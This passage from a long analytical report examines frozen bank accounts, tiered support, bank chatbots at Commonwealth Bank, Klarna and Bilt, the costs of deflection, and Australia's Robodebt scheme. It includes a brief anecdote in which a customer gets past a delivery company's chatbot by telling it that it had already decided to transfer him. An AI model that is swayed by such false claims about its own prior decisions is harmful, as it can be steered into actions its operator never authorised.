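Going to a branch may not help, because branch staff often have to phone the same support lines. In South Carolina in 2023, a business owner received letters saying that Bank of America would close her ten accounts. The number on the letters led to a recording that said the decision was final. Her branch manager, who could not believe the bank would do this without a reason, called the number and got the same recording. On another number he reached an employee who promised to look into it but came back with the same answer, and the manager could not keep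 her accounts open. More branches would still help many people. *Access to Banking Services*, an independent review for the British government, reports that about 15,000 bank branches have closed since the 1980s and that the remaining services do not meet the need for help in person.

According to McKenzie, almost every financial institution has an escalations team that can fix unusual problems, and reporters, regulators and customers who know which executive to write to can reach it directly. CBS News' *What experts say about how to deal with bad customer service* describes Charlotte Warren, an Illinois woman whose bank refused a cheque from the U.S. government after the bank's software flagged her account. Employees couldn't or wouldn't fix the problem. She and two other customers, with almost $90,000 at stake between them, won their disputes only after the television station got involved.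 Similarly, nobody from the bank contacted the PNC customer until she posted about her experience on social media.

McKenzie defends the tiers because they save money. A case handled by the escalations team can cost more than 100 times as much as one handled by ordinary support, and cheap support is part of the reason a teenager with a paper round can have an account. Replacing Tier One with a chatbot is cheaper still. Cost is a good reason not to send every caller to an expert, but a weaker reason for choosing who gets one the way banks do. McKenzie says that customers often have to sound like professionals to get through, which favours people who already know how to deal with institutions over people whose problem is urgent.

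### Secrecy and speed

Even an employee with the time and skill to help may not be allowed to say what happened. American regulations forbid a national bank and its staff to disclose a suspicious activity report (SAR) or anything that would reveal that one exists. The bank must refuse to produce a SAR even if it receives a subpoena. To avoid leaks, most banks keep these reports in a separate system that only the responsible staff can open, so the agent on the phone usually doesn't know whether there is one. In Britain, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it a crime for bank staff to reveal a report if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. Under the same Act, a bank that moves money it suspects is criminal may commit an offence unless it has reported the suspicion and obtained consent, so a British employee may be unable to release the money or explain why.

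The case for secrecy is that a money launderer who hears about a report can move the rest of the money, warn his associates and destroy evidence. If he learns which transactions prompted the report, he can also disguise the next ones better. An innocent customer would benefit from the same information, but when the bank files the report, it doesn't yet know whether the customer is innocent.

Banks also have a strong reason to act quickly. In the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the most common complaints about checking and savings accounts in 2025 concerned deposits and withdrawals, and many involved withdrawals that were fraudulent or induced by a scammer. Companies often refused to refund them. If a bank waited for an employee to examine every suspicious transfer before blocking it, more customers would lose money this way.

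These arguments justify a sudden freeze and silence about any report, but not leaving an innocent person without her money for months. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports on Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego who says that Bank of America closed his account with about $50,000 locked inside. Eighteen months later he was suing to get it back. Whatever the bank suspected, the need to act within seconds cannot explain a delay that long.

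A bank can sometimes describe the transactions that worried it without saying whether it reported them. Delaney's bank, for example, explained that the cash deposits were the problem. A bank can also ask a customer where a payment came from, a question Filutowski could have answered with the sale papers for his car. Without a question or a reason, a customer doesn't know what evidence to send and cannot easily meet even the low standard of showing that an error is possible.

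Secrecy can also keep a bank from correcting a simple mistake. McKenzie gives the example of a suspicious activity report filed on the wrong person because two of the bank's systems list different owners for an account. To sort this out, the bank might have to tell the customer that it had investigated her, which it is not allowed to do. He expects that as long as this rule exists, many innocent Americans will lose their accounts and never learn why.

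### Complaints in the United States

The CFPB received about 104,200 complaints about checking and savings accounts in 2025, on problems ranging from overdraft fees to fraud. The total leaves out customers who didn't know about the regulator or didn't write to it. In 92% of the complaints that companies answered, customers said they had first tried to resolve the problem with the company. Companies closed 83% of the complaints with an explanation and no relief. They gave money in 10% of cases and some other remedy, such as restoring access to an account, in 5%.

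When customers complained that they could not access their deposits, companies typically cited suspected fraud or extra checks on new accounts, and pointed to agreements that let them block any transaction. They lifted restrictions after a review unless they decided to close the account. Customers also complained about long waits, transfers to the wrong department, and agents in the right department who were unhelpful or contradicted each other. Companies typically replied that they had found no errors in how staff handled the calls.

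The Senate minority staff counted 8,056 complaints about closures alone over three years, just over half of them about the four largest banks (JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Bank of America and Citigroup). The numbers seem to have jumped more recently. *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reports that more than 20,000 consumers had their accounts abruptly terminated in recent months. If the experts mentioned in the title are right, many of these banks were responding to government policy, and software that judged individual customers better would not have changed that policy.

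Anthony (2026), in *Understanding Debanking*, a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, likewise attributes most closures to pressure from government and not to political or religious bias. Insurance Journal's *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order* (2025) found that less than 1% of detailed closure complaints over 13 years alleged such bias. That is weak evidence about the banks' motives, since many of these customers never learned the reason. (In October 2026 a regulator found that nine large banks had had policies that may have restricted customers over their views, according to International Business Times UK's *Top US Banks Had Policies That Could Restrict Customers* (2026).)

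The story of the South Carolina branch manager came from a customer's written account of a complaint, published by the CFPB. Such cases will soon be harder to study, because the bureau announced in August 2026 that it would stop publishing these accounts, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026) reports. The bureau argued that the accounts were of little use to the public, could mislead readers and could unnecessarily harm companies' reputations.

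### The British ombudsman and the new notice rules

British banks closed 453,230 accounts in the latest year covered by a freedom of information request, up from 408,000 the year before and 45,091 in 2016–17. O'Donnell (2026) reports in *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* that banks gave financial crime as the main reason in most cases. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, says banks close accounts only after extensive review and investigation. If so, employees were involved in many of these closures, and customers who ask for a human to look at their case would often be asking for a second person to review it.

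British customers can take their case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms. In its guidance *Bank account closures*, the service tells banks that it usually considers a clear explanation of the closure, the evidence for it, the bank's internal policies and its notes of contact with the customer. It can tell a bank to reopen the account or to pay for losses and distress. This gives the customer access to a person who can ask for the reason and change the result. In one of the service's published case studies, a bank closed Geraldine's account instead of her twin sister's.

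Few people get as far as the ombudsman, which received roughly one complaint for every hundred closures. It received almost 3,900 complaints about closures in the year to April 2024, 44% more than the year before, according to Today in the Markets' *'Debanking' complaints to UK financial ombudsman surge*. Grampian Online's *Debanking complaints surge 44% as businesses hit by account closures* reports that the ombudsman upheld 36%, up from around 27%. We cannot conclude that 36% of all closures were unfair, because people with a good case are probably more likely to complain. But in the cases the ombudsman upheld, the bank had already had a chance to correct its decision and still had not treated the customer properly.

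More recent figures do not separate account closures from other problems. The Financial Ombudsman Service received 32,900 complaints about current accounts in 2025/26 and upheld 30% of complaints across all products, according to its annual figures, *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. It received another 8,900 complaints about current accounts between April and June 2026, which International Adviser's *FOS sees slight uptick in complaints in second quarter* attributes mainly to fraud and scams.

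The process is also slow for someone without money. A bank has eight weeks to answer a complaint about a closure before the ombudsman will step in, and just over half of all the ombudsman's cases then take more than three months to resolve.

The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025 normally require a bank to give 90 days' notice before closing an account if the contract was made on or after April 28, 2026. The bank must also explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, and tell the customer how to complain. For older contracts, the minimum notice is still two months, and the new duty to give reasons does not apply.

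The new rules have broad exceptions. A bank does not have to give any notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account in connection with a serious crime, or if it cannot complete the identity and background checks that money-laundering law requires. Any conflicting legal duty also overrides the rules. Customers whose banks close their accounts for commercial reasons get the 90 days' notice and an explanation, but many of those whom software has wrongly flagged may get neither, because banks attribute most closures to financial crime.

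### A human decision, reviewed by the same human

In New Zealand, a woman whom the Banking Ombudsman Scheme calls Poppy had trouble opening a term investment in May 2023 because staff gave her conflicting information. She called the contact centre to complain and went back to the branch, where, according to the bank's records, she behaved aggressively. The bank told her it would close her accounts and ban her from its local branches. A manager had made the decision to close the accounts, without any flag from software, after listening to recordings of her calls and disliking how she spoke to staff.

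Poppy denied being aggressive and denied the bank's claim that she had filmed in the branch. When she complained formally, the bank passed the complaint to the man who had made the decision, and he upheld his decision. By the time she reached the ombudsman, the bank had closed her account. Her elderly parents had to change banks too, because she managed their affairs and could no longer enter a branch.

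Banking Ombudsman Scheme staff reviewed the customer's calls and found her mostly calm and polite, if sometimes abrupt (*Bank's closure of customer's accounts based on flawed assessment of her behaviour*, 2024). They criticised the bank for never asking for her side and for not giving the complaint to an independent employee. The bank then accepted that its assessment was flawed, apologised, paid her $2,000, withdrew the ban and said it was willing to have her back.

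A person judged Poppy's individual case and later reviewed it with the power to reverse the decision, which is what many people with frozen accounts ask for. But he was reviewing his own decision, so he would have had to find himself at fault to reverse it, and he did not ask Poppy what had happened. The ombudsman's staff were also people, but they had no reason to defend his decision.

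## Banks that replaced telephone staff with bots

Tier One agents are the easiest bank staff to replace with software because they mostly follow scripts. A bot that talks to customers by phone or text can work at any hour and costs far less per contact. Companies use the term *deflection* for a bot handling or ending a contact without an employee. Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the payments company Klarna both expected bots to do the work of many employees, and both publicly changed their plans in 2025.

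### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because it had put a voice bot on its line for incoming enquiries. These were half of a round of 90 job cuts, according to the Cootamundra Herald. In Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025), a spokesman said the bank's technology made it easier and faster for customers to get help, partly by automating simple queries.

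Commonwealth Bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace relations tribunal for not being open about the numbers, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

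Both sides could have been right. If a bot takes 2,000 calls a week but customers make 3,000 more than before, employees still have 1,000 extra calls to answer. Even if demand had stayed the same, 2,000 calls a week divided among 45 people is about 44 each, or nine per working day. An employee on a 38-hour week would have to spend over 50 minutes on each call to fill her time. So either these employees did a lot of other work, or the bank expected the bot to take many more calls later.

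On August 21, 2025, the bank withdrew the cuts. It told the human resources magazine HRD that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). It apologised and let the 45 employees choose whether to keep their jobs, move to another job in the bank or leave. The Australian technology magazine Information Age reports that the union credited the reversal to weeks of pressure from workers.

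The bank's explanation is too vague to show whether the bot handled calls badly or calls rose for an unrelated reason. The bank also made no promise to callers about reaching a person. The episode is good evidence that the bank misjudged how many employees it needed in 2025, but weak evidence about how well its bot served callers, and even weaker evidence about the voice systems available in late 2026.

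### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, stopped hiring anyone but engineers in December 2023. Early the next year, it introduced a customer service assistant that ran on OpenAI's models. Klarna reported that the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, over two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and resolved them in under two minutes on average, according to the trade publication CX Dive. Klarna also said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024) and expected it to improve that year's profit by $40 million (EMARKETER, *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*).

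If 700 people had handled those 2.3 million conversations, each would have had about 3,300 a month, or roughly 150 per working day. Even agents who handle several chats at once could manage that only if most questions were short. The assistant was therefore probably answering many easy questions, which is useful, but we can't tell from the total how it handled a disputed debt.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost when organising its customer service, and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a human, according to Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*. Klarna began a pilot in which students, professionals and entrepreneurs would answer customers remotely, with flexible shifts like those of Uber drivers.

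One aim of Klarna's pilot was to replace the few thousand agents it already employed through outside contractors. Many of the new agents would therefore replace other people, although many headlines described the pilot as Klarna replacing its bot with people. The bot still handled two-thirds of inquiries, and Klarna kept its policy of not replacing most employees who left.

The bot's workload seems to have grown since. By early 2026 Klarna said it was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Miller (2026), in *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges*, puts it at around 800 agents and 1.3 million inquiries a month, and describes the service in June 2026 as a mixture of AI and human agents. Sacra also notes that Siemiatkowski has spoken of using humans for "VIP" service. If Klarna comes to offer human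 agents as a perk, the customers who get one may not be those with the most serious problems.

Siemiatkowski didn't publish a measure of the quality he thought Klarna had lost. Klarna reported that response times had improved by 82% since the assistant's launch and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%, which suggest that service had improved. Perhaps the bot did well on easy questions, which dominate the averages, and badly on the few hard ones. Repeat issues may also have fallen partly because some customers gave up.

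### Why a firm can profit from hassle

*Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) presents a mathematical model of why a company might organise its support in tiers even though customers hate it. In the model, the first employee a customer reaches has limited authority to pay compensation. To get more, she has to go through the extra time and annoyance of taking the claim to a higher level, such as a manager. She does so only if the extra money is worth more to her than the hassle.

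A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the company gains. Suppose a bank owes $100 to each customer who complains, and a manager always pays in full. The amount a customer would pay to avoid the hassle of reaching the manager is spread evenly from $0 to $140 across customers.

If the first agent can't offer any money, about 71% of customers decide that $100 is worth the hassle of going on to the manager, so the bank pays an average of $71. If the first agent can offer $30, going on gains a customer only another $70, and half of them do it. The bank then pays $30 to one half and $100 to the other, an average of $65.

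Offering a little is therefore cheaper than offering nothing, because it satisfies some people who would otherwise have collected the full amount. If the first offer is r dollars, a share (100 − r)/140 of customers still goes on to collect the full amount, and the bank pays an average of r + (100 − r)²/140. This average is lowest when r is 30. The saving from a small first offer could explain why companies often give junior agents a small budget for keeping customers happy but no power to settle a claim properly.

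The customers lose more than the bank gains. The $30 offer saves the bank $35 per customer compared with paying everyone $100 at once. Half the customers go without $70 each, and the other half get their $100 but lose an average of $35 in time and annoyance. Customers therefore lose an average of $52.50 each, of which $17.50 benefits nobody.

Zhu told the Star Tribune, for *'Your call is important to us'*, that a tiered design can "definitely" raise profits while annoying customers. The newspaper reports that he and Dukes relied on anecdotes and published reports and did not measure customer service across industries. Their model shows that hassle can be profitable, but not that any particular bank planned it. As McKenzie's defence of tiers suggests, a company may not want experts to spend their day on forgotten passwords. Whatever its motive, the company would save money when customers abandoned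 claims, and a manager who sees refunds fall may not look into the reason.

A bot can reduce or increase the hassle for callers. Using one that settles a problem in two minutes or transfers the caller immediately is less trouble than waiting on hold for forty minutes. But a bot that keeps offering the same irrelevant menu adds another obstacle before the caller can reach even the first level of human staff.

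### One deflection rate, two different results

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 complaints and owes 300 of those customers $100 each. An employee costs $8 per contact and a bot costs $0.50. If every customer reaches an employee, the firm spends $8,000 on staff and $30,000 on refunds, or $38,000 in total.

Now the firm makes customers go through a bot that cannot issue refunds before they can reach an employee. Six hundred customers give up, including 150 who are owed refunds. The other 400 reach an employee, and the 150 of them with valid claims get their refunds. The firm spends $500 on the bot, $3,200 on staff and $15,000 on refunds, for a total of $18,700. It saves $19,300, of which $15,000 is refunds it owed but did not pay and $4,300 comes from cheaper service.

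Compare this with a bot that can issue refunds and correctly resolves the same 600 complaints:

| | Employees only | Bot that customers abandon | Bot that resolves complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints that end with the bot | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Deflection rate | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Valid claims paid | 300 | 150 | 300 |
| Cost of service | $8,000 | $3,700 | $3,700 |
| Refunds | $30,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
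| Total cost | $38,000 | $18,700 | $33,700 |

The two bots have the same deflection rate, and a manager who looked only at that rate and the total cost would choose the one that customers abandon. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) makes the same complaint about "containment", an industry term for keeping conversations away from paid employees. Under that measure, a customer who closes the chat without asking for an agent counts as a success, whether she got her answer or lost patience.

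In this example, the bot filters out bad claims slightly more than valid ones, which could be an argument for using it. About 64% of the customers with no valid claim gave up, but so did 50% of those the firm owed money, because whether people persist depends on their time and patience as well as how good their claim is.

Several other measures would help to tell the two bots apart:

- *Repeat contacts* show how many customers come back about the same problem, including those who try by phone after a chat has failed. A low number is encouraging but can also mean that people have given up altogether.
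- *Reversals* are cases in which an employee changes the bot's answer. If the bot had told all 400 persistent customers that they were owed nothing, employees would reverse it in 150 cases, or 37.5%.
- *Refunds paid* should stay roughly the same when a firm changes only how it answers complaints. If they fall by half while the firm makes as many mistakes as before, customers are probably abandoning valid claims.

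None of these directly shows what happened to the 600 people who stopped at the bot. The reversal rate covers only those who persisted, and in this example they had valid claims more often than those who gave up. To find out whether the bot solved people's problems, the firm could have an employee check the accounts of 60 of the 600, picked at random, which would cost $480 at $8 each. The employee would find about 15 unpaid refunds, so the firm could estimate that it owed money to 150 of the 600, give or take about 60.

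It would also need to count customers who take their business elsewhere. If all 150 unpaid customers left, losing more than about $129 in future profit from each would wipe out the $19,300 saving. The risk of losing customers is lower when leaving is hard, as it is for someone whose money is in a frozen account.

### What customers report about bank bots

In June 2023 the CFPB published *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a report on how banks and other financial companies were using bots in customer service. PBS reported the bureau's finding that older people, and people whose first language was not English, could get stuck in a loop, unable to reach an employee. One customer complained to the bureau that there was no way to contact a person "who can actually resolve the situation". This customer wanted a human with the authority to fix the problem. Because the CFPB collects complaints, it hears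 mostly from people whose problem the bot didn't solve. Many bots of that period also followed fixed menus or matched keywords, so the report is now more useful as a history of those bots than as a guide to current models.

Customers still report similar problems. Resolver's *Artificial Incompetence* (2026) collects accounts that British customers sent in response to a call for stories. One man, whose credit card payment date appeared as "N/A", says the bot at his bank, Lloyds, replied with irrelevant questions and never passed him to anyone. A woman with a regional accent says automated phone systems keep asking her to repeat herself, so she either gives up or waits a long time for a person.

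A third customer, Pete, realised he had given his debit card details to a scammer. He spent 25 minutes reaching a person at the shop whose name the scammer had used, and about 45 minutes with Britain's fraud reporting service, which told him to call his bank. At NatWest he went through several automated loops. The first employee he reached heard his whole story before saying she didn't deal with such cases, and the second sorted it out. The bots delayed him while a thief might have been using his card, but so did an employee in the wrong department. Resolver handles consumer complaints and has an interest in publicising them, and it didn't check how often this happens.

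In the United States, the campaign group Protect Borrowers and a centre at Columbia Law School produced research on automated customer service in 2026. New York City cited it in October when proposing a rule against "doom loops", according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). Sam Levine, the city official responsible for the proposal, had been on the group's advisory board, according to its statement *Sam Levine Brings Deep Expertise Protecting Borrowers and Holding Financial Actors Accountable* (2025). This connection is no reason to dismiss the research, but it means the city's endorsement adds little independent support.

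Moneywise's *Pope Leo's bank hung up on him when he called customer service* reports that the 2026 J.D. Power survey of retail banking found a sharp decline in customer satisfaction in the second half of 2025. The survey also found that 20% of customers were gradually moving money to another bank, up from 17% a year earlier. Banks may not notice this "soft switching" for some time because these customers keep their old accounts open.

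Moneywise suggests that AI could be to blame, but J.D. Power found strain in phone, branch and online service as well as automated support. A bank's phone service could be worse because its bot failed or because the bank hired too few people. J.D. Power also sells research and advice to companies that want better scores, so it benefits when banks worry about customer satisfaction.

General attitudes to AI don't help much in separating these causes, because people with any view of AI may have had a bot quickly handle a simple request, such as correcting an address. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation that campaigns for stronger protections, surveyed 4,073 adults in September and October 2025. In that survey, 38% thought the risks of AI in financial services outweighed the benefits, 23% thought the opposite and 39% were unsure.

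### The case for automation

Waiting is a hassle too, and bots can reduce it for almost everyone. A customer who works during office hours can report a lost card at midnight. Klarna's assistant worked in more than 35 languages, which few call centres could match around the clock. In a TD Bank survey reported by Moneywise, almost half the people were open to using an AI assistant for simple tasks such as paying bills, but more than 80% wanted to be able to reach a human when they called.

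Lower costs could also help people with small claims, because banks could afford to investigate complaints they would otherwise refuse without much thought. Suppose a customer disputes a $5 fee. If an employee costs $8 per contact, the bank loses money by investigating, even when the customer is right. A bot that costs $0.50 per contact could check the account, find the mistake and refund the fee.

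Service from human staff is often bad too. Father Tom McCarthy, a friend of Pope Leo XIV, says the Pope phoned his bank in Chicago to change the phone number on his account. He answered the security questions correctly, but the employee told him he would have to come in. When he asked whether it would matter if he told her he was the Pope, she hung up. He eventually got the number changed because he knew someone who could reach the bank's president. Most customers would have been stuck, though the employee was following the rules and was reasonably suspicious of a caller claiming to be the Pope.

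The technology has also improved greatly since banks installed their first chatbots. A menu bot fails when the customer's problem isn't on the menu. With a current model, customers can explain an unusual problem in their own words instead of fitting it into the bank's categories. The model can respond with sensible questions and compare a letter with the account.

There is less evidence about how well bots handle actual customer service than about what the models can do. Klarna's faster responses and fewer repeat issues support the case for bots, but these are the company's own figures for its own product. They also compare one period with another, so other changes at Klarna could have contributed. A more convincing test would randomly assign callers to a bot or an employee, then compare how many valid claims were paid in each group and how much time the callers spent. Counting paid claims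 would also show whether a quick and polite bot was failing to get people their money.

### A bot that understands but cannot pay

A bot may correctly identify that a bank charged a customer twice but be unable to refund the money because the bank hasn't connected it to the payment system or allowed it to issue refunds. Customers of Bilt, an American company whose credit card can be used to pay rent, described a similar problem after it relaunched its cards in early 2026. They complained of missed rent and mortgage payments, late fees, and AI agents that could not carry out their requests, according to Protect Borrowers (2026).

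Christina, a law student in Boston, told Protect Borrowers that Bilt paid her rent almost a week late. Bilt's text bot replied that the company was too busy and told her to email, and her email got a generic reply that didn't address the problem. A better model would have written a more relevant reply, but she also needed someone to get the money to her landlord. Bilt reportedly told other customers that no live specialist was available because of high volume. Protect Borrowers chose these accounts to persuade regulators to act, so they don't show how many customers got good service.

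There are good reasons to limit what a bot may do. A mistake in its instructions can affect thousands of customers before anybody notices, and people will try to manipulate it. Elliott, another of Resolver's contributors, got past a delivery company's bot by telling it that it had already decided to transfer him. His complaint seems to have been genuine, and he only reached an employee, who didn't solve the problem either. If the same trick had produced $100, many people with no complaint would have started using it.

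But these risks justify limiting the bot's refunds more easily than banning them. In the invented example, the bot that resolves complaints costs $4,300 less than employees. It could mistakenly pay $100 to 43 of the 450 people with no valid claim, almost one in ten, before those savings were gone. The firm could also cap refunds, let the bot pay only when the firm's records confirm the error, and send all other complaints to an employee.

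The harder problem is that the firm saves another $15,000 if the bot cannot issue refunds and customers give up. A more accurate model doesn't remove this incentive, and a more persuasive one might talk more people out of valid claims. Unless withholding refunds costs the firm money through lost customers, penalties or lawsuits, it has no financial reason to let the bot issue them. A right to reach a person doesn't necessarily change this. California will require businesses to try to connect chatbot customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), but the employee they reach may have no authority to refund them.

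Some lenders now let borrowers who fall behind ask an AI for more time or smaller payments, and employees review cases in which the borrower still cannot afford the terms, according to PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI 'Still Too Much'?* (2026). This division of labour is sensible if employees are allowed to offer something the AI could not, but if they have to stay within the same limits, a borrower who asks for a human will get the same terms.

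## Australia's automated welfare debts and payment cancellations

Australia has twice automated decisions about people on benefits in ways that broke the law. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme nicknamed Robodebt, the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. From 2022 to 2024, another system cancelled jobseekers' payments although the law required someone to consider their circumstances first. Services Australia, called the Department of Human Services during most of Robodebt, paid the benefits in both cases.

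### Averaging a year's income

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report those earnings to the agency, while employers report each worker's pay to the tax office. From 2004 the agency routinely compared the two sets of figures and found about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. Compliance officers investigated around 20,000 of the most suspicious, because investigating the rest would have cost too much. They checked each person's file and made enquiries before deciding whether they owed anything.

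In its 2015 budget, the government expected the new scheme to recover A$1.5 billion from the cases nobody had investigated. After pilots that year, an online system came into full use in September 2016. Because it skipped most of the investigation, it could produce about 20,000 notices a week, which matched the number of cases officers had investigated in a year.

As Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains, the department divided a person's annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly earnings. If this estimate didn't match the earnings they had reported, the system could raise a debt automatically.

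Suppose a shop assistant earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings. She reports this correctly. She earns A$13,000 over the year, an average of A$500 a fortnight. Suppose also that her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
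| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$500 | A$500 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | No benefit to reduce | A$0 |
| Reduction using the average | No benefit to reduce | A$200 |

The system therefore calculates that the department overpaid her by A$200 in each of 13 fortnights. It bills her for A$2,600, although she was entitled to all the money she received.

Averaging would have been accurate for someone with the same pay all year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for a public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many recipients don't work standard full-time hours. Averaging is a particular problem for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. People also tend to claim unemployment benefits because their income has just changed, so the method suited few of the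 people the department used it on.

A mismatch like the shop assistant's was a good reason to ask about her income, and officers had once used mismatches that way, but Robodebt treated them as proof of a debt. Australia later held a royal commission, its highest form of public inquiry, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. The commission's 2023 report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

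### The recipient's burden of proof

The burden of proof moved from the department to the recipient, who now had to show that she had not been earning while she was on benefit. If she did not enter better information online, the department could use her average income.

This was hard to do years later. The department pursued supposed overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, and some of the debts went back further than the tax office asks Australians to keep records. The shop assistant might need payslips from an employer that had since closed. The notice did not show when the overpayment had happened or how the department had calculated it, so she might not know which payslips to look for. If she didn't respond, the department could send debt collectors or take her tax refund. Some people had to start repaying while they were still contesting the debt.

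The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, found in 2017 that when the online system started, the first letter left out the number of the department's compliance helpline, which made phoning harder. Going to an office did not necessarily help either, because an internal instruction leaked in January 2017 told staff to send people who disputed a debt to the website instead of dealing with it in person. A recipient could therefore reach an employee and still have to prove her case online. Holmes later criticised the government for disregarding the many recipients who had neither the means nor the ability to use an online system.

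In its first inquiry, which began in 2017, a Senate committee found that the department had a conflict of interest, because it recovered more money when people found it harder to prove their real income. A bank with a bad bot can also save money when customers give up on refunds, but the department could collect money from people who gave up, even if they had never owed it.

Some recipients were already in great difficulty when the letters arrived. Holmes's report, quoted in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, describes families who received a debt notice at Christmas and young people driven to despair by the demands. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

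### Why warnings and rulings did not stop it

Government lawyers had advised before the scheme began that it would not comply with the legislation. When Holmes later questioned one of the lawyers, he or she agreed that officials who received unfavourable draft advice simply left it as a draft. The commission found that public servants knew the scheme would use averaging but misled the cabinet by not mentioning it.

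Colleen Taylor, a department employee, also noticed the problem and tried to raise concerns in 2017. In 2024 she received a public honour for her efforts to expose the scheme. Whiteford gave a warning from outside the department in 2017, and recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he thought "they can't possibly have done that". The scheme had already faced heavy public criticism by then, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

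After a 2017 investigation, the ombudsman recommended that the department reassess debts, write clearer notices, help people gather evidence, and tell them that it would average their income if they did not respond. These changes could have helped the shop assistant find her payslips, but she would still have had to disprove an unlawful calculation.

People could also appeal to a tribunal, and Community Legal Centres Australia reports that numerous first-level decisions rejected averaging. Each decision settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department did not appeal the cases it lost to the next level, where a decision would have been public. A tribunal member could understand the problem and correct the case in front of her, but the department kept using the same calculation for other people.

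The government stopped relying on averaging only after a court case brought with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. In November 2019, it agreed to Federal Court orders declaring that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It also announced that it would no longer raise debts without other evidence, such as payslips.

### What Robodebt cost

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The two headcounts seem to cover different groups, since some people who received notices may not have had debts that depended on income averaging.

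By September 2019, the government had spent A$606 million on the scheme and recovered A$785 million, an apparent gain of A$179 million that was far below the original forecast. In May 2020, it promised to repay 470,000 debts in full. The refunds came to about A$751 million, leaving the government with a loss of more than A$570 million before compensation.

In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion. Most of this was refunds of money the government had unlawfully taken and the cancellation of debts it had no right to collect. Only about A$112 million was for compensation and legal costs. In October 2022 a new government dropped the debts of another 197,000 people whose cases were still under review. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval, after lawyers appealed using evidence that had emerged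 since the first settlement.

A public service investigation led to fines and demotions for officials but no dismissals. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former senior public servants had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, and referred nobody for prosecution. Robodebt had some features of an accountability sink for the people who received letters, but investigators could eventually trace decisions to particular officials.

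### A discretion missing from the software

The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises jobseekers who don't meet the requirements for income support, such as searching for work and attending appointments. Outside organisations called employment services providers help most of them look for work and record any requirements they miss. A jobseeker who misses one without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether she can meet her requirements, and if it decides she can, she enters the "penalty zone".

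Her first failure there without a reasonable excuse costs her one week's payment, and the second costs two. After the third, the agency cancels her payment, which was already below the poverty line, and she has to wait four weeks and apply again.

Until April 2022, the law said the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty if a person in the penalty zone had no reasonable excuse. Under that rule, a Services Australia officer discussed the failure with the jobseeker and decided whether the excuse was reasonable. If it wasn't, the officer recorded the failure and the computer cancelled the payment.

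Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the officer also had to decide whether cancelling the payment was appropriate for this person. For example, if a jobseeker missed a morning appointment without an excuse but turned up later that day, an officer could accept that she had failed a requirement and still let her keep her payment.

The software gave the officer no such option. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), it kept cancelling the payment as soon as an officer recorded a failure, and the officers did not consider the second question. That made the cancellations unlawful, even when an officer would have cancelled the payment anyway. Between April 8, 2022 and July 4, 2024, the agencies made 985 such decisions, affecting 964 people.

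These people spoke to an officer who judged part of their case, so their cancellations were not fully automated. But the officer judged only the excuse, and the computer turned that judgement directly into a penalty.

### How two agencies missed one word

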